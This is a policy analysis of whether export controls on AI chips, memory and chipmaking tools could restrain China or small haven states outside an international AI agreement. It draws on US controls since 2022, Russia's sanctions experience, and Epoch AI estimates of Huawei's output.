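# Can denying chips restrain a major power outside an AI agreement, or only small states?

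## How AI chips are made, and what it means to restrain a country

Developers train and run advanced AI systems on specialised chips, and companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control the hardest steps in making the best ones. Those countries' governments can therefore try to slow another state's AI work by stopping sales to it. The United States has done this to China since October 2022, and has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of some chipmaking machines too.

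Refusal to sell is also part of proposals for an international agreement to limit frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. A *holdout* is a state that stays outside such an agreement, or leaves it, and keeps developing what the agreement restricts. Some holdouts would be *havens*, small states without a chip industry where developers could work free of the agreement's limits. A *major-power holdout* has a large economy, its own chip factories and its own AI researchers. China is the usual example, though the United States could be one. *Supplier control* means that states or firms that provide chips, parts, tools or rented computing refuse to supply certain buyers.

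Most analysts accept that supplier control over chips would hurt a small haven, but they disagree about whether it would hurt a major power. Most of their evidence comes from the controls that the United States placed on China to protect its lead, not to enforce a treaty.

### Inside an AI chip

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that holds several dies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes a leading AI chip as logic and memory combined on a shared base.

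The logic die does the arithmetic, and how much it can do depends heavily on how many transistors the manufacturer can fit on it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints about 224 million transistors per square millimetre with the process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, prints 113 million with its best process in mass production. SMIC can make up only part of the difference with bigger dies, because a single die cannot exceed about 850 square millimetres and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it.

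A logic die sits idle when data reach it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data faster. Manufacturers stack memory dies and place the stack right beside the logic die. Thousands of tiny connections link the two through an interposer, a slab of silicon beneath both.

Packaging, the assembly of these pieces, has become a difficult stage of manufacturing in its own right. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, so a packaging failure wastes a lot of expensive silicon. A designer who lacks one of the ingredients can sometimes use a substitute, but the chip may be slower as a result. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, probably fitted its Ascend 950PR with slower but more plentiful memory, and that chip moves data at half the rate of Huawei's best 2025 model.

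### From design to data centre

Nvidia, the Californian company whose chips dominate AI, designs its chips and pays other firms to make them. Its engineers use specialised design software, a field that American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence lead. They then send the finished design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. TSMC is the foundry for Nvidia's leading chips.

Inside the foundry, machines build up the circuits in layers. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the material beneath, add new material and repeat. The projection step, lithography, largely determines how small the transistors can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older type. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength and print finer lines in a single pass. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands,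 sells them. A factory with only DUV machines can partly make up the difference by exposing each layer several times, but this slows output and raises the cost and the risk of error. SMIC uses this method because China cannot buy EUV machines.

Chipmaking requires many machines besides the lithography tool. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research for process tools, KLA for inspection and Cymer for light sources, along with Tokyo Electron of Japan. The American share of this equipment gives Washington legal reach abroad. Its foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to foreign firms that use American technology, software or equipment to make certain goods, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A factory in Taiwan can therefore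 need an American licence to ship the chips it makes.

Three firms make HBM in volume: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC does much of the advanced packaging. Server makers then build the packages into racks, and data-centre operators add power, cooling and networks. Some operators, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out the computing power. *Remote access* means renting computing power in another country's data centre without receiving the chips.

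A *chokepoint* is a step in this chain that only a few firms or countries can perform. EUV lithography, leading-edge fabrication and HBM are the clearest examples. Fabrication, packaging and memory have also all struggled to keep up with demand, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, cited in ABC News's *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). While that shortage lasts, a supplier loses little by refusing one customer, because others are waiting to buy.

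No country controls all the chokepoints. If the United States stayed outside an agreement, it would still have Nvidia, Micron and most of the toolmakers just named, but the members could try to deny it Taiwanese fabrication, Dutch lithography and Korean memory.

### Four things a supplier can refuse

Finished chips are the most obvious thing to deny. A buyer with no other source, such as a haven, can't add computing power once deliveries stop. But chips already in place keep working for years, and buyers often see a ban coming. The Congressional Research Service says that Washington's slow rule-making, and the temporary licences that sometimes followed a new rule, may have given Chinese firms time to stockpile. Sellers also adapt. After the first limits in October 2022, Nvidia cut the rate at which its chips exchange data with one another from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the altered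 versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

Components, such as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and logic dies that a foreign foundry makes to a domestic design, matter only to a state that assembles its own chips. How soon it feels the loss of them depends on how many it has stockpiled. The United States imposed controls on HBM sales to all of China in December 2024, but Epoch AI estimates, using a model, that Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory runs out only during 2026. On that estimate, the controls took more than a year to have their full effect.

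Denying manufacturing tools takes even longer to have an effect. A factory that cannot buy new machines keeps running its old ones, and the loss shows years later, when competitors have moved to a finer process or when the factory wants to expand. Cutting off servicing works faster, because the machines need spare parts and visits from the maker's engineers. The October 2022 rules did this in part by restricting "U.S. persons" from supporting certain production in Chinese plants, according to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025). CSIS describes a further step, which is to deny China the parts it could use to build its own machines. That can take the longest to matter, since those machines may not exist yet.

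Remote access is the easiest to cut off, because the provider can close the account and leave the customer with no hardware. But the customer can move to another willing provider within days, so a refusal works only when nearly all the large data-centre operators join it. The United States left remote access largely open until a rule of November 2026.

To restrain any holdout quickly, members of an agreement would therefore start by denying it chips and rented computing. Also denying it chipmaking tools and components would add nothing against a haven, which has no chip factories. Against a major power, those controls would provide most of the restraint, but they would take longer to work.

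### Counting computing power

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. American regulators have used total FLOP to set legal thresholds. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights (the numerical parameters) of closed models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

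AI chips vary widely in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's rated processing power by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half a unit. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million units, or nearly four per chip.

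The two measures combine in a simple formula:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at low precision. Suppose a developer gets a third of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 10,000 H100s a little under six months, and 100,000 of them about two and a half weeks. A state with fewer chips can often complete the same run by taking longer.

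The H100-equivalent compares chips by their rated computing power and leaves out memory, networking and software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their rating implies, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

### Prevent, delay, or keep behind

Restraining a country can mean preventing it from ever reaching some capability, delaying it, or keeping it behind the leader. Measuring prevention requires a fixed threshold, such as a training run of a given size. Measuring delay requires guessing when the country would have reached the capability without the control, which nobody can observe. Measuring whether a country has been kept behind requires comparing it with a leader that is also advancing.

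According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington's stated aims are to sustain an American lead and to slow China, so strict prevention was never the main test of the controls. They look strong as a way to sustain the lead, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. But 4 per cent of Nvidia's output is still about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Under the assumptions above, a twentieth of those would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under six weeks. The controls would therefore fail if their purpose were to prevent a run of that size, even though they keep China far behind.

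A ban might also delay a country by several years but push it to build factories it would otherwise never have paid for, so that the banning country's lead eventually disappears. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the October 2023 controls, describes American policy as a wager "that time and innovation are on its side" while China speeds up its search for substitutes.

For this reason, the two camps often cite statistics that measure different things. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), from a Taiwanese market-research firm, expects domestic products to take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. That forecast is compatible with Epoch AI's 4 per cent, though the first figure suggests a failed blockade and the second a successful one. Chinese firms can fill most of a market that foreign chips barely reach and still produce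 a small fraction of what Nvidia does. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts China's logic manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC.

How restraint is measured matters more for an agreement to limit AI than for a race. If the members stop at some level of capability, a holdout that is four years behind and keeps its pace will catch up in about four years. That lag gives the members time to take other measures, but it cannot substitute for prevention if nobody should have the capability.

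### American controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The Congressional Research Service sets out the steps up to September 2025, of which these are the main ones:

- October 2022: Washington requires licences to send China advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, a package that Gibson Dunn's *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022) calls an "effective embargo".
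- October 2023: It extends the limits to the A800 and H800, and to certain transactions anywhere on behalf of companies with a Chinese parent.
- December 2024: It adds HBM, packaging tools and more chipmaking equipment.
- January 2025: It issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme in three tiers, and tells foundries to check more closely whose chips they are making.
- April 2025: It halts sales of the H20, Nvidia's next reduced chip for China, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
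- May 2025: It abandons the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for design software.
- July and August 2025: It drops the software requirement and allows the H20 again, for 15 per cent of the proceeds.
- September 2025: It withdraws, from the end of the year, the standing permission for Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China to receive American equipment.

Policy then moved in both directions:

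- December 2025: President Trump says Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States, ABC News reports.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) puts the change into effect through case-by-case review; in July an official tells Congress that H200 exports have been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).
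- May 2026: The Bureau confirms that Chinese-owned subsidiaries need licences wherever they are, a point that Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) says may have gone unenforced for 18 months.
- November 2026: Washington brings in controls on remote access and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

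Those who trust supplier control expect China to stay well behind, because it must rebuild several of the world's hardest industries at once while Nvidia, TSMC and ASML keep improving. Skeptics expect that refusing to sell to China will make it independent of these suppliers sooner, and think it can reach dangerous capabilities before then with the computing power it already has.

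## Why denial works against states without a chip industry

A state without an advanced chip factory must buy all its AI chips from abroad, and only a few companies sell them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team builds on this in its proposed treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. The team thinks many of the problems that non-members could cause go away "if they simply don't have the chips".

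### From the first order to the last working chip

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, and an order that large is hard to hide. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report). Epoch AI therefore uses customs records to estimate where the chips end up.

Even disguised shipments can show up in customs data. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Those servers had already arrived by the time anyone compared the figures, so the data help suppliers close a route more than they help stop a particular delivery. But a small haven would probably find smuggling harder than China does, because a billion dollars' worth of servers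 would stand out in the trade of a country that had hardly bought any before.

The MIRI team expects a haven's stock of chips to dwindle after a ban, because chips break down with use and become obsolete with age. Only breakdowns reduce the haven's computing power, and the team gives no failure rate, so members of an agreement shouldn't count on breakdowns to eliminate that power quickly.

Obsolescence is easier to quantify. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a state that held 1 per cent of the total and bought nothing more would hold 0.3 per cent after one year and less than 0.03 per cent after three. Sales have grown more slowly, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling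 every 9 months*. Even if total capacity grew at that slower rate, the state's share would fall to about 0.06 per cent after three years.

As a haven's share of the world's computing power falls, it becomes less competitive but no less dangerous, because its chips can still complete the same training run and better algorithms may let them do more. Its share would also fall more slowly if the members of an agreement stopped expanding their own data centres.

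The haven could try to build its own chip factory, but the governments that denied it chips can also deny it chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory. The MIRI team thinks it would be "virtually impossible" for an outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies.

If China stayed outside the agreement, it could supply havens with chips, but only those it could spare from its own developers.

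### Where the world's AI computing is

Researchers have counted the places that host AI computing and, separately, estimated how much each country has. In *人工智能计算主权*, a study of "compute sovereignty" from Oxford and Aalto universities, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu counted the places by surveying nine cloud companies that together hold about 70 per cent of the world market. They listed each company's "cloud regions", which are clusters of large, connected data centres.

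ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 regions, spread across 33 countries, had AI chips. The chips were suitable for training models in 24 of those countries, and only for running them in the other nine. Brazil was the only one of the 33 in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. The Decoder, a news site that also covered the study, reports that more than 150 countries had virtually no computing power for training.

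The count leaves out private clusters, government machines and smaller local providers, so a country missing from it may still have some AI chips. It also treats a small site and a huge one alike. OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes the method, warns that the count records which types of chip a place offers, not how many.

Counting regions can be misleading. The European Union has 27 of the 132 regions, one more than the United States. But MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart based on data from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, puts the EU's share of frontier AI computing at less than 5 per cent and the US share at 75 per cent.

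Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. It puts the American share of new computing power at 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but its share of computing power is smaller because it relies more on weaker chips.

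*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China's share of the world's AI computing higher than Epoch AI's newer figure does, at around 15 per cent in March 2025, and the United States' share at around 75 per cent. The difference does not necessarily mean that China's share has fallen, because the older estimate came from a list of known clusters. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Clusters*, say that list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total performance. On either estimate, all countries other than the United States and China together have between a tenth and a fifth of the world's AI computing. Pilz and colleagues describe even Germany, Japan and France as marginal.

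Even a government with a large data centre within its borders can depend on foreigners to run, repair and expand it. Hawkins and colleagues examined how much AI computing each country hosts, and which countries' companies own the data centres and supply the chips. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions in the study, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Nvidia supplied most of the chips.

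### What different states would lack

Hardly any country has anything close to a full AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity. Companies based in the United States and China supply several elements in most or all layers. Many countries in South America, Africa, South-East Asia, the Gulf and Eastern Europe have companies in only one or two.

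The table sorts states by what they would lose if every supplier refused them.

| Group | Examples | What they would lack | What they would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small importers | Algeria, Peru | Chips and rented computing | Downloaded models, local researchers |
| Rich importers | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | New chips, spare parts, foreign operators | Installed chips, money, energy |
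| Large economies without leading-edge chip factories | India, Russia, Brazil | Advanced chips and the tools to make them | Engineers, a large home market, many trading partners |
| Holders of one chokepoint | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | The steps that other countries perform | Their own step, which they can refuse in return |
| China | – | EUV machines, foreign memory, Nvidia's best chips | Chip designers, chip factories, installed DUV machines |
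| United States | – | Taiwanese fabrication, Dutch lithography, Korean memory | Nvidia, Micron, most of the leading toolmakers |

Denial is easiest against small importers, because they have few chips and no step of the supply chain to withhold. States that control one chokepoint depend just as much on foreign suppliers, but they can hurt the countries that cut them off. South Korea could not replace ASML's machines, for example, and few AI developers could do without Korean memory. An agreement therefore needs these states as members, since each could also break the embargo by selling to a holdout.

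Rich importers are harder to restrain than the word "haven" suggests. Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract AI developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia. It still projects that all countries outside the United States, China and Europe will together have only around 11 per cent of the world's AI computing by the end of the decade. But if a Gulf state filled its data centres with chips before rejecting an agreement, it would still have a large working stock after a ban on sales.

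Suppliers have some influence over that stock too. Washington has attached security conditions to its chip sales to the Gulf, and American companies also run data centres abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. The paper points out that a government can use operators to regulate chips that have already left the country, which a ban on new exports cannot do.

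A host government could respond by seizing the building. It would then have to run the machines without the operator's staff, which would be difficult but perhaps possible for a rich state.

The MIRI team sees the same danger and considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join the coalition. Its draft treaty would also require a state that withdraws to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters. This would help if the state complied, but a government that wanted to leave in order to use its chips would have strong reason to refuse.

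### Russia since 2022

Russia is the best test of whether size can make up for a missing chip industry. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition that included the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan restricted exports of war-critical goods to Russia. The coalition later drew up a tiered Common High Priority List of 50 types of product. Integrated circuits (chips) are in the top tier, and the rest of the list ranges from radio parts to bearings and machine tools.

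Russia's total imports of these goods at first fell to well under half of their pre-war level, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), written for the KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre. Imports from China began to recover by late 2022, and China now supplies about three-quarters of the total, up from between 25 and 30 per cent before the war. The total still has not returned to its pre-war level, although the arms industry needs more of these goods than it did then.

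China has not replaced Western suppliers of chips to the same degree. Russia had bought most of its top-tier items from the Netherlands, spending roughly $20 million a month there in 2021 and $63 million that December, apparently to build a stockpile before the invasion. Hong Kong is now the largest source, but its monthly sales hardly make up for the lost Dutch deliveries alone, and many of the chips are probably Western products that dealers there have resold.

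Russia now imports more machine tools than it did before the export controls, because China makes them and was willing to sell. A large state can get around an embargo much more easily when a country that hasn't joined the embargo makes the product.

Other evidence suggests a smaller effect on chips, or none in the first year. A Reuters investigation of commercial customs records, carried by The Moscow Times (2024), found that the declared value of Russia's semiconductor imports had "risen sharply", although the US Commerce Department estimated that Russia had lost nearly 70 per cent of its access to chips. Ukrinform's *Despite sanctions, Russia increases microchip imports in 2022* puts these imports at $1.8 billion in the first nine months of 2021 and $2.45 billion in the same months of 2022.

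These findings conflict less than they seem to. The KSE Institute relies on other countries' reported exports to Russia, because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade data. The institute acknowledges that this undercounts the trade, so the true fall was probably smaller than its figures imply. The higher figures measure spending, which can rise by 36 per cent while the number of chips falls if prices rise by more than 36 per cent.

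The second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) compares what Russia pays with what other buyers pay. In 2025 Russia's premium on listed goods from China reached about 300 per cent, so it paid about four times as much as China's other customers. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over the world price was below 50 per cent for most of the war, and it seems to have fallen recently.

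The 300 per cent figure is a poor guide to chip prices, however, because the premium on Chinese goods was smallest in the top two tiers, which include integrated circuits. Machine tools were among the goods with very large premiums. The tracker also does not attribute the changes to the controls. Higher prices may therefore explain part of the extra spending in 2022, but these data cannot show that prices explain all of it.

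Studies of wider groups of goods also find that Russia adapted, but with difficulty and at higher prices. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) finds that countries outside the sanctions fully replaced the lost imports of two-thirds of the products it classes as strategic. Prices across all Russian imports rose by 15.7 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2022. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?* (Kossek and Stewart, 2024) found that most of the electronics Russia was importing still carried Western brands, but had become more expensive and complicated to buy.

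Imports of Intel and AMD processors fell much more steeply, from about 537,000 in 2023 to 37,000 in 2024, according to official Russian figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD imports in Russia fell by up to 95%*. Russian companies dispute this, and a well-established black market sells processors that customs officers don't record, so the real fall was probably smaller.

Pressure on middlemen can work quickly. India's exports to Russia of one tier of listed goods, including electronic components and navigation equipment, averaged at most about $10 million a month in 2023. In July 2024, a senior US Treasury official reportedly wrote to Indian banks to warn them about such transactions. The threat behind the letter was secondary sanctions, which punish companies in other countries for dealing with the target. The exports reached $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in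 September.

Russia has thus remained dependent on foreign chips without losing access to them. A large state outside an AI agreement would probably find AI chips harder to get than Russia has found chips for its weapons. Weapons makers can use ordinary chips that distributors worldwide keep in stock, and a small parcel may be enough for several missiles. A training cluster needs thousands of costly processors of a few types, along with servers, networking equipment and technical support. But resellers have supplied China with AI chips in bulk, so the difference is one of degree.

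### What a haven can still do

A haven that cannot buy chips can still use computing, models and people from elsewhere, including from members of the agreement. The most obvious way is to rent computing. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The United States could therefore close most of the rental market to havens by regulating these five companies. A haven could still rent from other providers, or conceal its identity by renting through a company in a member state.

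The MIRI team's treaty would address this by checking what members' large clusters are used for, whoever the customer is. This is a stronger safeguard than a list of banned customers because it doesn't depend on knowing who is really paying, but it requires members to accept inspection of their own data centres.

Supplier control is even less effective against open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights. Epoch AI asked one of them, GLM 5.3, to attack the Firefox browser. The model studied security patches that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they fixed, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). A haven could afford to do the same and would not need a large cluster. It would need many more chips to offer such a model to millions of customers or to train a better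 one, so denial would still make both difficult.

Researchers can also move to a haven. The MIRI team notes that relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of arrivals could make a large difference to a small country. These researchers could also find ways to train capable models with less computing power, which would gradually weaken the embargo. But the team thinks a state with little computing power would need many years of research to offset the coalition's advantage this way.

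Its treaty would forbid members' citizens and companies from funding, teaching or assisting banned research anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work. Members would have to enforce those rules against their own people, and some might be tempted not to. A government that had promised to stop could secretly move a project to a haven and supply the money, staff and computing itself.

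## The case that denial can hold back even China

China makes its own AI chips, so an embargo could not cut off its supply as it could a small haven's. Those who think denial works even against China argue that its factories make too few chips, and too weak ones, to come near the output of Nvidia and its suppliers. They attribute much of that shortfall to the export controls.

### Quality times quantity

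The total computing power a company produces is the power of each chip times the number of chips it makes. Huawei acknowledges that its chips are weaker than Nvidia's and plans to compensate by making more of them. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that this cannot work, because the controls limit the number of chips as well as their quality. Without EUV machines, SMIC fits fewer transistors on each die and gets fewer working dies from its factories. Without foreign HBM, Huawei cannot turn all of its dies into finished chips.

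McGuire wrote the analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, after President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025. He deliberately used generous production figures for Huawei of 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's computing output falls from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei loses ground even though its chip numbers grow fivefold while Nvidia's little more than double, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output.

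McGuire's generous figure for 2025, 800,000 chips, turned out to be about right. McGuire called it double the highest public estimate, but *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, had already estimated 805,000. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 for 2025 and 1.5 million for 2026, which is halfway between McGuire's middle and generous cases. Huawei has therefore made more chips than McGuire thought likely, yet its computing output is still below 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

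McGuire thinks China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, which leaves computing power as the one clear American advantage. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI developer Anthropic, similarly calls chips and chipmaking tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI" and describes refusing to sell them to China as perhaps the most important single step. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, which gives Amodei a commercial interest in the policy, so the production estimates are better evidence for it than his support.

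### Where 1.5 million chips come from

Epoch AI's model of Huawei's 2026 production starts from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is harder for Huawei to get than logic dies. Epoch estimates how much HBM Huawei can get from each source and identifies which Huawei chips could use it. The last column of the table converts each group of chips into H100-equivalents using their rated speed.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
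|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Half of the chips do not use HBM. Huawei said that the 950PR would have HBM of its own design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. Epoch AI doubts this, partly because in a photograph that seems to show the chip, the memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Huawei sells the 950PR for reading prompts, a task that suffers less from slow memory than writing answers does. To answer a question, a language model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and for each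 piece the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory again. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at writing answers.

To get the 910C figure, Epoch AI subtracts the foreign HBM that Huawei has used from the amount it stockpiled. Chinese firms had accumulated about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million. Huawei's production up to the end of 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, allowing for packages that fail in assembly. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 chips at eight stacks each, again allowing for failures. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because Huawei probably used smuggled memory in some of its 2025 chips, which would have left more of the stockpile unused. It calls its estimates of smuggling highly speculative.

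Huawei's 1.5 million chips are about a quarter of the number that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell, and the average Nvidia chip is nearly seven times as powerful. Huawei's total computing power is therefore a little under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure reaches only 6 per cent.

In this total, the older 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100 and the newer 950 as about 0.5. McGuire noticed the same decline in Huawei's published plans and took it as a sign that Chinese factories were struggling. Epoch AI's explanation supports this. Many of the 910C's logic dies came from TSMC, through a shell company that got around the controls, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. For the 950, Huawei shrank each of the two logic dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC would have thrown away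 too many of the larger ones.

### When the foreign memory runs out

Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese makers of HBM, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT from SemiAnalysis, which expects the company to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of this memory at first and 65 per cent by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

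If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output in 2026 would be about half a per cent of Nvidia's. By 2028 it would reach roughly one million H100-equivalents, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, which Epoch AI expects to approach 100 million. CXMT's HBM production is growing so fast that most of each year's wafers come too late to count towards that year's output. Epoch AI's assumptions about this timing cut its 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

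The 1 per cent figure is closer to a lower limit than a forecast, because it also leaves out chips like the 950PR, which use slower memory than HBM. If the 950PR's memory is Chinese, as Epoch AI thinks likely, then Chinese memory of both kinds supports about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's plans through 2029 show no further chips of this kind, but it could make more of them if HBM stays scarce.

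Recent reports suggest that HBM is very scarce in China. No Chinese company was yet making it in volume in late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), so Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks optimistic. Huawei has not said who supplies the HBM it ships, and it has reportedly told some customers to find their own HBM, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). Huawei also plans to present an HBM design with twice the density of data connections of the Korean firms' current products, according to *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (TechNode, 2026), but the design won't relieve the shortage until a factory can make it in volume.

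The price of the 950DT has also risen by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, which meant Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much.

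Epoch AI tested whether smuggling could close the gap by supposing that in 2028 Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it. This would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers it implausible. Huawei's output would rise from just under one million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, still only 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Amodei similarly argues in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that traders can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade in finished chips but would find it hard to hide ten billion.

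Epoch AI's most favourable case for China assumes that by the end of 2030 Chinese memory makers will process two million wafers a month, well above a published estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. China's HBM capacity would then be 18 times its level at the end of 2026. Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The Huawei figure is a rough calculation that depends on a chip whose specifications the company has not published.

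### Why the chip gap widens while the memory gap narrows

Epoch AI breaks down the difference in output into how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte. The figures again assume that Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
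| Nvidia's advantage in total computing | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The third row is the product of the other two. Nvidia's advantage in memory shrinks because Chinese production starts from almost nothing and can multiply within a few years, while Nvidia's suppliers are already large. Chinese manufacturers should also learn to waste fewer wafers.

Nvidia's lead over Huawei in chip performance is growing. Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion operations a second at the lowest common precision, compared with two quadrillion for Huawei's Ascend 950. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, reaches about 35 quadrillion, or 17.5 times the Ascend's rating. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. The 970 would come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, so even if Huawei keeps to its plan, it will remain about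 four years behind.

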